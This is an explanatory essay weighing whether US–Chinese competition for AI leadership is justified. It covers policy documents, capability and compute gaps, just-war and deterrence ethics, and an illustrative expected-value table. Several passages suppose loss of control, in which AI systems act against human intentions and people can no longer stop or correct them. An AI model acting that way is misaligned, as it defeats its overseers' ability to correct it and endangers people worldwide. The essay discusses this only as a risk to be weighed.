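# Is competition between states for AI leadership justified, and how do domestic uses of AI bear on the answer?

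## What are states competing for?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work that used to need human thought, such as writing, translating, programming or planning. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most attention has gone to large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and, in recent versions, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Private companies build nearly all of the strongest models, and nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese. But governments fund research, approve data centres, buy AI for their armies and ministries, and control which chips can be imported or exported. Many governments now say their country must lead in AI.

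AI leadership can mean four things: having the best models, having the most compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI), using AI most widely in firms, schools and hospitals, or being furthest ahead in military use of AI. A country can lead in one without leading in the others. The United States is ahead of China in models and chips, while China installs more industrial robots and generates far more electricity. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, divides leadership differently. It has written of a lead in "model intelligence, adoption, and global distribution", where distribution means whose products the rest of the world relies on.

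Competition in AI is any effort by a state to get or stay ahead of others. It becomes a race when being first takes priority over caution. A government can compete without racing, for example by subsidising chip factories. It is racing if it waives safety tests so that its companies can release a model before a foreign rival does. People often use the two words interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell which of these policies they mean to defend.

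They also disagree about what AI development will lead to. Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time, so the frontier moves with every major release. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI at least as capable as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence would far exceed humans at nearly all of it. There is no agreed test for either. Someone who expects superintelligence soon will see a lead of a few months very differently from someone who expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did.

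Two dangers come up throughout the debate. The first is a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind, even if nobody wanted a conflict. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them.

### What governments say they want

The United States states its aim explicitly in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan opens with a statement by President Trump that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, annotated in the Center for a New American Security's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic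 and military benefits (its *AI Action Plan* website has "security" instead of "military"). It cites the space race as a precedent. The plan has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. Trump signed executive orders the same day to promote exports of American AI technology and speed up permits for data centres.

"Ecosystem" is a vague word that covers at least three of the four kinds of leadership. When arguing, though, American officials tend to return to models. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* (December 2026), David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at "only six to nine months" and concluded that every month counts.

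China's government set its goal earlier, in the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, which stated the ambition of becoming a global AI leader by 2030, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney. The main policy since then is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), commonly called "AI Plus". It mostly concerns the use of AI, in six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030, though it is unclear what counts towards those percentages. It wants China to have fully entered a "smart society" by 2035. The governance chapter includes early warning for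 public security, which is a form of monitoring citizens.

The State Council also set goals for inputs in the same document. It asked for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, a national computing network, and open-source models with international influence. It also called AI an international public good and backed the United Nations as the main channel for governing it. A later manufacturing policy, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, promotes the extensive use of three to five general-purpose models in factories and specialised models for every industrial sector.

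In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan interpreted all this as a programme for spreading a useful technology and said that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. Other observers dispute that China is staying out of the race.

Smaller powers mostly want to rank near the top in AI and depend less on the two leaders. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 aims to make the European Union a global leader in AI and to at least triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 calls for the country to make AI as well as buy it, and to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030.

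None of these documents settles what a lead in AI would be for. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) describes three answers found in Washington, usually left unstated. The first is that a country that masters AI before its rivals gains general power over them, and its values spread as a by-product, much as British institutions spread with the steam engine. A second group thinks countries are competing over the values that companies and governments build into AI products. Chinese regulations, for example, require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values". On this view, the country that exports the most AI systems spreads its norms the most. A third group focuses on the rules that rivals may eventually agree on, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons, and wants the United States to draft them. These goals call for different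 kinds of leadership. Dominance requires the best models, and perhaps the most chips, but a cheap, widely used model may do more to spread values than a better one that few can afford.

### The best models

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how many months ago an American model first scored as well as the best Chinese model does now. The time China will need to match today's best American model could be longer or shorter than this if either side speeds up. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

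The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached similar figures in 2026. In May it examined V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4 was about level with two-month-old American models on DeepSeek's own tests, but on CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Beijing start-up Z.ai, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025 that was roughly half a year older. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result, but unpublished tests are harder to train for, and its estimates are close to Epoch's.

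The opposite reading is that China has caught up. The case for it seemed strongest in July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and K3 did beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building web pages. But on the 35 tests Moonshot itself selected, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 12, by the blogger scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world that month. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, the best American model scored 65 on the same firm's index and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's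 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of that gap comes from a change in the firm's mix of tests.

A figure from Stanford University has been more widely repeated than any of these. Stanford's AI Index of April 2026 put the American lead in performance at 2.7 per cent and said the gap "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to a question and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, and a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the difference in points is meaningful but the percentage means very little. A difference of 39 points implies that voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons, excluding ties. In May 2023 the difference was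 more than 300 points, according to figures in Fortune (2026), which implies about 85 in 100 or more. The gap that ordinary users notice has therefore shrunk a great deal. The models differ more on harder work, for which the lag in months is the better guide.

Late-2026 estimates of the American lead over China are fairly close. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in The Freedom Frequency in November, put it at six to nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December, puts it at six to seven months, and its author guesses at two more because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months before release. For public models, six to nine months seems a fair estimate.

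### Compute and electricity

The American lead in compute is much larger, but its size depends on what one counts. Wang put American capacity at roughly seven times China's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a factor of five. ChinaTalk cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American AI companies have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Wang's estimate and the Institute's can both be right, because Wang compared countries and the Institute compared leading AI companies, which have only part of each country's chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), combined. American export controls on chips account for part of the American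 lead.

The American lead in models is shorter than the country's advantage in compute would suggest. The Institute for Progress calculated that a sixteenfold advantage should be worth about 13 months. It attributed the shortfall of about six and a half months to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The evidence for attributing that much to distillation is thin, as ChinaTalk conceded, and several leading Chinese companies deny relying on the practice.

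China, by contrast, leads in electricity. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States roughly 200, according to Wang, who also counted 39 nuclear plants under construction in China and none in the United States. Much of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which run only part of the time, so these capacity figures overstate the difference in electricity produced. China generates about twice as much electricity a year as the United States. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), Qian warned against reading too much into this lead, because industry consumes almost two thirds of China's electricity and power does not help a data centre that has no advanced chips to run. For now chips are the tighter limit in China, though power would matter more if the chip shortage eased.

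Talent is harder to assign to one country. According to Qian's figures, researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

### Use in the economy and in the military

Whether China or the United States leads in AI use depends on the measure. Chinese factories install more robots than those of any other country, and China produces more AI patents and publications, as Fortune reported from the Stanford index. In a Stanford survey that Wang cited, 84 per cent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. The United States is well ahead in consumer products and income. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many in a week, and China's six leading AI companies together earn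 about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

Price complicates the comparison. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing firm Vals AI had seven models build the same fictional online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. The job cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI's budget model cost only $4.35, so low prices are not unique to Chinese models. Polsia, a start-up in San Francisco, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model, and larger American firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash have also adopted Chinese models. Each such switch increases both American use of AI and the reach of Chinese products.

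Military AI is the hardest use for outsiders to compare, because armed forces publish little about the AI they field or how well it works, and public rankings of models do not cover it. Chan noted that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack, and the American plan lists military benefits among its aims. The closest thing to open evidence is about hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), by British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks. A preliminary test of one start-up's model is poor evidence about what the Chinese or American armed forces can do.

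## What would justify the competition?

To justify competing in AI, a government has to show that competing is better than the other policies open to it, once its rivals have reacted. Knowing exactly where it stands in AI is not enough. How much it has to show depends on the policy. A subsidy for chip factories mostly costs the country's own taxpayers and needs about as much justification as any other industrial policy. Waiving safety tests needs more, because it may endanger people who had no say in the decision, and bombing a rival's data centre needs more still, because it would be an act of war. Most of the philosophical argument is about racing, which governments might actually choose and which could do great harm to other people.

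*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes two claims that politicians often conflate. The prudential claim is that racing serves the state's own interest. The moral claim is that racing is right given everyone's interests, including those of people in the rival state and in countries that are not racing. A state that made itself safer by exposing the rest of the world to a serious danger might be acting prudently but wrongly. A state might also have a duty to hold back even if doing so somewhat harmed its own interests.

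Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue mainly against the prudential claim, because it is the less demanding of the two. They think their arguments also defeat the moral claim, and this seems mostly right, since the catastrophes they fear would hit other countries as well as the one racing. But showing that racing is bad for the racing country would not answer someone who believes that a democracy ought to race at its own expense to save other countries from tyranny.

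The opposite mistake is to treat the national interest as settling the question, because even a prudent government can pursue a bad goal. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* defends realism, which judges foreign policy largely by its consequences for the state, but concedes that prudence cannot supply a policy's purposes.

### What the case for racing assumes

Both claims hold only if powerful AI is near. If AGI were fifty years away, a government would have little reason to cut corners now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an AI as AGI only if it matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field, but they say the argument works equally well for any AI powerful enough to let its owner dominate other states.

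A lead also has to confer great power. The reasoning is that AGI could do most or all human work, that large numbers of AI systems working together would speed up science and industry, and that a state with a vastly better economy and technology would soon have a vastly better army. That state would eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that even if such an advantage is possible in principle, the United States may be unable to get it soon enough to make competing worthwhile. He adds that being much stronger is not enough, since the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq.

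A smaller advantage could still be worth having, since it might bring export earnings, better weapons or a stronger position in negotiations. But the other countries could catch up later, so coming second would be a setback rather than a disaster. A government that expects only this kind of advantage has a reason to compete, but a much weaker reason to accept danger to be first.

It must also matter who holds the power, and the two claims differ most on this point. The prudential claim requires only that a rival with a decisive advantage would threaten one's own country. Officials in Beijing and Washington could both sincerely say this. The moral claim requires that one state's lead be much better for the world than the other's, which cannot be true of both. Americans who make the moral claim usually argue that a democracy would be less likely to abuse its position, either because it would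 leave other countries alone or because it would spread democratic government.

The last of the four premises that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify is that the rival is racing or soon will be. If this is false, a state has time to be careful, and by racing it may provoke the race it fears. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, and they say nobody could be certain of this. Even if they are right, this leaves a gap in their case, because many advocates of racing say that China will race regardless, and a government that thinks this 80 or 90 per cent likely still needs an answer.

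Advocates of racing also assume, often without saying so, that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion partly by whether it accepts this assumption. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence soon, think its builders can control it, and conclude that the first builder will overpower everyone else. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree about AI's speed and power but expect humans to lose control of it, in which case no state wins. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the balance of power between states, and competition in AI is more like competition in any other important industry.

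Only the dominance doctrine includes all the factual premises needed to justify a race. Many experts hedge between the doctrines, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge, and a sensible government would too. It would then have to decide how much danger to accept for the sake of dominance that winning the race may not bring.

One argument for moving fast is that if AI could cure diseases and make people richer, it would be better to have those benefits sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this among the reasons people give for racing. The argument favours speed, but it does not show that one state must be first, because a patient who needs a new drug has no particular reason to care which country's AI found it.

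### Duties to citizens and duties to everyone

Most people think a government may care more about its own citizens than about foreigners. Its citizens elected it or pay for it, live under its laws, and rely on it for protection. Realists go further. Bellamy, a scholar of the ethics of war, quotes the political scientist Steven Forde's summary of their view that if other states refuse to act for the common good, a state that does so alone may be acting immorally, given what it owes its own members. On this view, a president who held back in AI while a hostile rival pressed ahead would be giving up safety owed to the citizens.

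Cosmopolitans reply that nationality is a poor reason to count someone's life for less. Favouring one's compatriots looks partly like loyalty to one's family, which nearly everyone accepts, and partly like favouring one's own race, which hardly anyone defends. Even the family comparison supports only limited favouritism. Parents may pay for only their own child's education, but they may not endanger another child to help their own come top of the class.

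Partiality toward one's own people can justify more when they are in danger. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka imagined a person in a room with dynamite that is about to explode. The person can escape serious injury only by throwing it out of the window, where it might hurt someone passing by. Kavka thought this permissible, and more clearly so if the person's family was also in the room. Partiality therefore seems to justify ordinary competition for jobs, income and influence, but it can justify exposing outsiders to danger only when the state is itself escaping a grave danger. An American or Chinese government that races merely to preserve a commercial lead does not meet that condition.

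Impartiality does not necessarily rule out racing. If a rival's lead would mean permanent tyranny, most people in the world, including many of the rival's own citizens, might be better off if someone else won. But an impartial defender of the race has to count everyone. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population and Chinese citizens about 17 per cent, so what is good for either country does little to show whether the race is justified.

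### Self-defence

Self-defence is the most familiar reason for a state to arm, and it is usually subject to three conditions. Force must be necessary, meaning that nothing less harmful would work about as well. It must be proportionate, meaning that the harm it causes is not out of scale with the harm it prevents. War must also be a last resort, after peaceful means have failed or when they plainly would fail.

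The harder question is when a state may act against a danger that has not yet arrived. Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), allowed a state to strike first only if it faced a "sufficient threat". The enemy must clearly intend to do harm and be actively preparing to do it, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. His example was the Six Day War of 1967. Egypt had massed troops near Israel, expelled the United Nations force between them and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and its president had declared that Egypt's goal in a war would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thought Israel was justified in attacking, even though Egypt probably did not intend to start the war.

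He did not count boastful speeches as a sufficient threat, nor the build-up of weapons in an ordinary arms race, unless it breaks an agreed limit. He also held that a state may not go to war just because a rival is growing stronger. By this standard, neither the present American lead in frontier AI nor a future Chinese lead would entitle the other country to attack the leader's data centres.

But a state doesn't need to face a sufficient threat to fund research or protect its computers, just as it doesn't need to face one to keep an army in peacetime. Self-defence plainly supports this kind of competition, and it also supports some pressure on rivals. In a preface written in 2006, Walzer discussed the containment of Iraq between 1991 and 2003 through an arms embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones. He argued that force short of war is much easier to justify than war, at least against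 a brutal regime that has attacked others or massacred its own people and might do so again. He denied that a regime's character is by itself a just cause for war. American export controls on chips are milder than anything done to Iraq, since they consist largely of refusing to sell, so they need less justification. But they still harm Chinese firms and users who have threatened nobody.

Racing is harder to classify because it may endanger the rival's people, one's own and everyone else without being an attack on the rival. Necessity is the most difficult condition for it to meet. Walzer preferred measures short of war whenever they offered "similar or nearly similar effectiveness", and the same reasoning favours safe competition over dangerous kinds. A government that wants to skip safety tests would have to show that better defences, a smaller lead or an agreement with its rival would not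 protect its people about as well. It would also have to show that the harm it expects to prevent justifies the added risk of a catastrophe.

### Could AI be a supreme emergency?

Walzer accepted that a danger may be so great that a state may do things the rules of war forbid, even attack civilians. He called this a supreme emergency. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004), sets out the two conditions. The danger must be imminent, not just feared for the future, and leave leaders no other way to fight and win. It must also be of an "unusual and horrifying kind", such as massacre on a large scale. Walzer thought that Britain's bombing of German cities met both conditions from 1940, when Nazi victory seemed close, until 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Germany had suffered its first reverses. He thought that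 neither Britain's later bombing of German cities nor the American destruction of Japanese cities met them.

The argument for racing sometimes has the same form. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose essays reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". World domination by a totalitarian state would be horrifying enough to qualify for Walzer's exception, but a fall in exports or prestige would not. Walzer thought most wars were about relative gains of that sort.

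The requirement that the danger be imminent is the greater obstacle. A state has to start racing years before its rival could dominate it, while the danger is still a forecast and the state can still negotiate, strengthen its defences or slow the rival down. By the time the danger is imminent, it may be too late to win a race. An exception that requires imminent danger therefore does little to justify a policy that has to begin years earlier. An advocate of racing could reply that the requirement should be relaxed because waiting would be fatal. But if a forecast of catastrophe were enough, a government could claim an emergency whenever its analysts were sufficiently worried. Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether one's enemies could use the exception too. If they can, a Chinese government that expected American domination could use it to justify racing.

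Philosophers disagree about whether the exception should exist. Bellamy objects that it contradicts Walzer's own view that civilians have a right not to be targets, and that it weakens the most important restraint on modern war. He also thinks the British example is wrong on both history and strategy, because Britain had substantial help from the Commonwealth in 1940 and had military targets to attack. In his view, leaders always have better alternatives. Lund (2011) defends Walzer in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, arguing that the exception is narrow and fits the value Walzer places on political communities.

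The comparison is partly unfair, because a state that races for AI leadership does not set out to kill anyone. Even Bellamy allows leaders in an emergency to take greater risks with civilian lives, provided that they aim at military targets and the deaths are only a foreseen side effect. So a genuine emergency could justify a faster and less cautious AI programme than would otherwise be acceptable. But it is hard to say that the United States faces one while American models are ahead.

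### Nuclear deterrence as a precedent

To protect themselves, states have already put the whole world at risk with nuclear weapons. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a superpower that sees the threat of retaliation as its only reliable defence against a nuclear attack, or against "nuclear blackmail leading to world domination". Retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and might end the human race. But the threat works only if the state means it, since a rival's spies might discover a bluff. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

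This conflicts with the common belief that if an act is wrong, intending it is wrong too. Kavka argued that the belief fails when the intention itself does some good. In his puzzle about rational choice, someone offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin that will make you very sick for a day. You would drink it the next afternoon. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but once you've been paid, you have no reason to drink. Likewise, a threat to retaliate has its deterrent effect before anyone retaliates.

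Kavka's argument depends on a principle about when consequences may override other moral rules. Very great harm must be at stake, and serious injustice must be likely if the state does nothing. The action must also carry no more than a small risk of something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. He added these limits so that even people who think some acts are always wrong could accept the principle.

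A race to prevent totalitarian world domination might satisfy the requirements about harm and injustice, but it fits the requirement of a small risk less well. Losing control of an AI system is not deliberate killing, so the principle does not strictly forbid racing on that ground. But Kavka's case for deterrence relied on the threat being very likely to prevent the disaster. Unlike deterrence, which succeeds if nobody uses the weapons, a race succeeds when somebody builds the dangerous system, and the builder may lose control of it even if everything goes to plan. Deterrence also preserves a balance between rivals, which a state seeking a decisive strategic advantage wants to end. The precedent is therefore much better support for keeping up with a rival than for trying to dominate it.

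Kavka's paradox also applies more directly to a government that thinks a race would be disastrous for everyone. Such a government might still announce that it will race if its rival does, hoping that neither will. By Kavka's reasoning, it could be right to make that threat sincerely, even if racing would be wrong once the threat had failed. But the threat has to be likely to work, and it would not deter a rival that already expects a race, because that rival gives up nothing by starting one.

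Nuclear deterrence also doesn't justify complacency. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, written nearly forty years after his book on the subject, Nye (2023) concludes that some risk is unavoidable and that the moral task is to find the best way to lower it. If AI is similar, a state with good reason to compete should still choose the least dangerous way of doing so.

### The people who never agreed to the risk

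Nearly four fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. They too would suffer if an AI race ended in catastrophe, yet neither government has asked whether they accept that risk. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin raised a similar objection to nuclear deterrence. According to Kavka, he held that a state making nuclear threats must be able to show the people it endangers that the policy benefits them on the whole. It would be very hard to show people in Brazil or Nigeria, for example, that an AI race benefits them on the whole, since many of them may care more about avoiding a disaster than about which superpower leads.

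Kavka thought Dworkin's demand was too strict. Governments quarantine people with contagious diseases without showing that the patients benefit, and most countries allow private cars even though cars also hit people who never drive. He proposed that a practice is justified if its benefits to some groups sufficiently outweigh the losses to others.

These examples help the case for racing less than they seem to. A person in quarantine is the source of the danger, but Brazil and Nigeria are not. Non-drivers live under the same government as drivers, so they can vote for speed limits and sue careless drivers. They also benefit from motor vehicles, such as when they need an ambulance. People in third countries have no comparable say over American or Chinese AI companies. Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because no country could then build a coal-fired power station. But the size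 of the risk and these people's lack of say both count against imposing it on them.

A leading state could share the benefits of powerful AI with other countries. As Mateusz recounts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that democracies do this with a growing group of countries in exchange for support for their strategy. That would improve the bargain for countries that accept, but any that decline would still bear the risk.

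Walzer's discussion of Iraq supports a more modest duty. He thought a straightforward comparison of costs and benefits supported invading in 2003 only if one was optimistic about the war, and that such optimism was not morally allowed when the risks fell on other people. Likewise, a government deciding whether to race should not use the most convenient estimate of the danger or of its own chances of winning.

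### A break-even test

A simple calculation shows how the factual premises combine. Let q be the chance of a catastrophe, which has a value of 0. Let w be the chance that one's own state leads if there is no catastrophe. U is the value of the world if one's own state leads and R is its value if the rival leads. The expected value of a policy is then

(1 − q) × [wU + (1 − w)R]

The chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplies everything else, because who leads does not matter if nobody survives. U and R have to include everyone in the world for the moral claim, but they include only the state's own citizens for the prudential claim.

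Suppose U is 1, R is 0.5, and a government is choosing between restraint and racing. All the numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of the real probabilities.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe (q) | Chance of leading (w) | Value if no catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 5% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.7125 |
| Racing | 15% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.765 |

Racing is slightly better than restraint, even though it triples the chance of catastrophe, because it makes the better state much more likely to lead. With everything else the same, restraint would be better if racing carried a chance of catastrophe above about 21 per cent, or gave the better state less than about a 68 per cent chance of leading.

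Restraint is also the better choice if R is above about 0.67. An R of 0.5 means that a world led by the rival is halfway in value between a world led by one's own state and a catastrophe. Someone who believes this should be indifferent between accepting the rival's lead for certain and tossing a coin that gives their own state the lead on heads and brings catastrophe on tails. If the catastrophe is human extinction, that is a very dark view of the rival. Someone who would refuse the coin toss has an R above 0.5, and someone who would refuse even a one-in-three chance of extinction to secure their own state's lead has an R high enough, in this example, to prefer restraint.

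Two people who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about the policy if they count different people's interests. Someone in a third country who sees little difference between the two leaders might put R at 0.9, which makes restraint worth about 0.90 and racing about 0.83. An American official who counts only Americans might put R at 0.2, which makes restraint worth 0.57 and racing 0.71.

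The premises of the case for racing affect these numbers. If a lead confers little lasting power, R is close to U, so there is little to gain from winning. If developers can reliably control powerful AI, q is low under either policy. How governments use AI on their own people can change both U and R.

Catastrophes also differ too much in severity to all be given a value of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people, or do something comparably bad. Most of humanity would survive a catastrophe that killed 100 million people, and who led afterwards would still matter.

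The formula also assumes that one state or the other must lead. Leadership could be shared, either by agreement or because neither side gets far ahead. Suppose restraint has a 50 per cent chance of producing a shared outcome worth 0.9, and each state has a 25 per cent chance of leading alone. Restraint is then worth about 0.78, compared with 0.765 for racing.

An expected-value calculation also doesn't protect anyone's rights, because it adds gains and losses together, and a large enough benefit to one group can always outweigh a danger to another. Someone who thinks people have a right not to face a serious risk of death for another country's advantage will not accept a higher expected value (0.765 against 0.7125) as a reason to race. Kavka would give the calculation more weight, but only when the aim is to prevent grave harm and injustice, not to make a prosperous country more prosperous.

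Most seriously, the example omits the effect of each state's choice on the other's. The 80 per cent chance of leading depends on the rival not speeding up in response. If both sides race, the chance of leading may go back to 50 per cent while the chance of catastrophe stays at 15 per cent or rises. With a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, the expected value is about 0.64, worse than if both had held back. Yet a state that holds back alone may do worse still, since it has less chance of leading and still faces much of the danger created by its rival's racing.

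## Does leading in AI make a state safer?

Governments that want to lead in AI usually give national security as a main reason. They expect faster research and production to bring better weapons and stronger cyber forces, which would deter or overpower rivals. Any of these steps could fail, and even if they all succeed, a rival that expects to lose its independence may fight while it still can.

### From better models to military power

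Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 *Situational Awareness* essays, that once AI could do the work of scientists and engineers, a country could get through decades of military research in a few years. It could run billions of AI researchers day and night. Robots would then take over factory work. The economy might grow by tens of per cent a year, and the country could build, for example, millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

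Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced, won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Guided bombs, better tank sights and early stealth aircraft were enough to produce this result. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

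The war is good evidence that a technological gap can decide a conventional battle, but no evidence that a year's lead in AI would become a 20-year lead in weapons. That would happen only if AI sped up testing and manufacturing as well as ideas. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats such an acceleration as possible but highly uncertain. Sceptics point out that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before an army can use it.

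Hacking is the easiest case to check, because the weapon is software and needs no manufacturing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can independently find software flaws and chain them into an attack. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that, with the model's help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. Anthropic is describing its own product, but its point about timing is sound, because a lead of a few months can let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers use them. The benefit is smaller where hospitals or power companies take a year to install the repair.

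AI could also make a country safer without helping it win battles. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), covers the resources behind national power and how well a government understands a changing situation, as well as deterrence and the use of force.

In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain these advantages by securing the supply chain for powerful AI, expanding quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from autocracies. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* recounts that the coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and would offer a share of AI's benefits to states that stopped competing with the coalition.

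Two former White House officials, Buchanan and Collins (2026), similarly argue in *The Bitter Struggle* that the United States and its democratic allies must not lose the contest over AI, but that how they win may matter most of all. In GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*, Ben Buchanan, who was President Biden's special adviser on AI, said the United States should stay ahead in innovation, apply its advantage to national security, and stop AI from concentrating too much power in companies and the state.

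### How wide would the lead have to be?

A lead gives a decisive strategic advantage only if its holder can turn it into usable weapons before the rival catches up. Aschenbrenner mostly had in mind a lead of about two years. He also thought a few months might be enough if there were an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within months. The American lead in public models is now six to nine months, which is too short by his main standard and could be decisive only if an intelligence explosion happens and the United States reaches it first.

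If progress is steadier, there may be no point at which one country has won. The Cipher Brief opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* describes AI as a continuous technology with no single threshold that gives a decisive advantage. It also puts the American lead at only two to three months, well below the estimates of Epoch AI and CAISI. Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line and warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest one. But it expects leads to grow, because a company with more compute can run more experiments and its models can increasingly help build their successors. The disagreement, still unsettled, is about how strongly AI speeds up its own development.

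Weapons also need much more than a good model. In September 2026 Amodei warned that Chinese projects with a lead in AI would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replied that somebody still has to design the drones, find the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move everything to the battlefield. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but objects that Amodei never says which capability would defeat which defence, or for how long.

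This objection weakens the case for American dominance more than the case for staying ahead. China already has the larger manufacturing base, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute ranks it first in 66 of the 74 critical technologies it tracks. Because a Chinese lead in models would add to these strengths, while an American lead would have to make up for them, even a small Chinese lead could matter more on a battlefield than an American lead of the same size.

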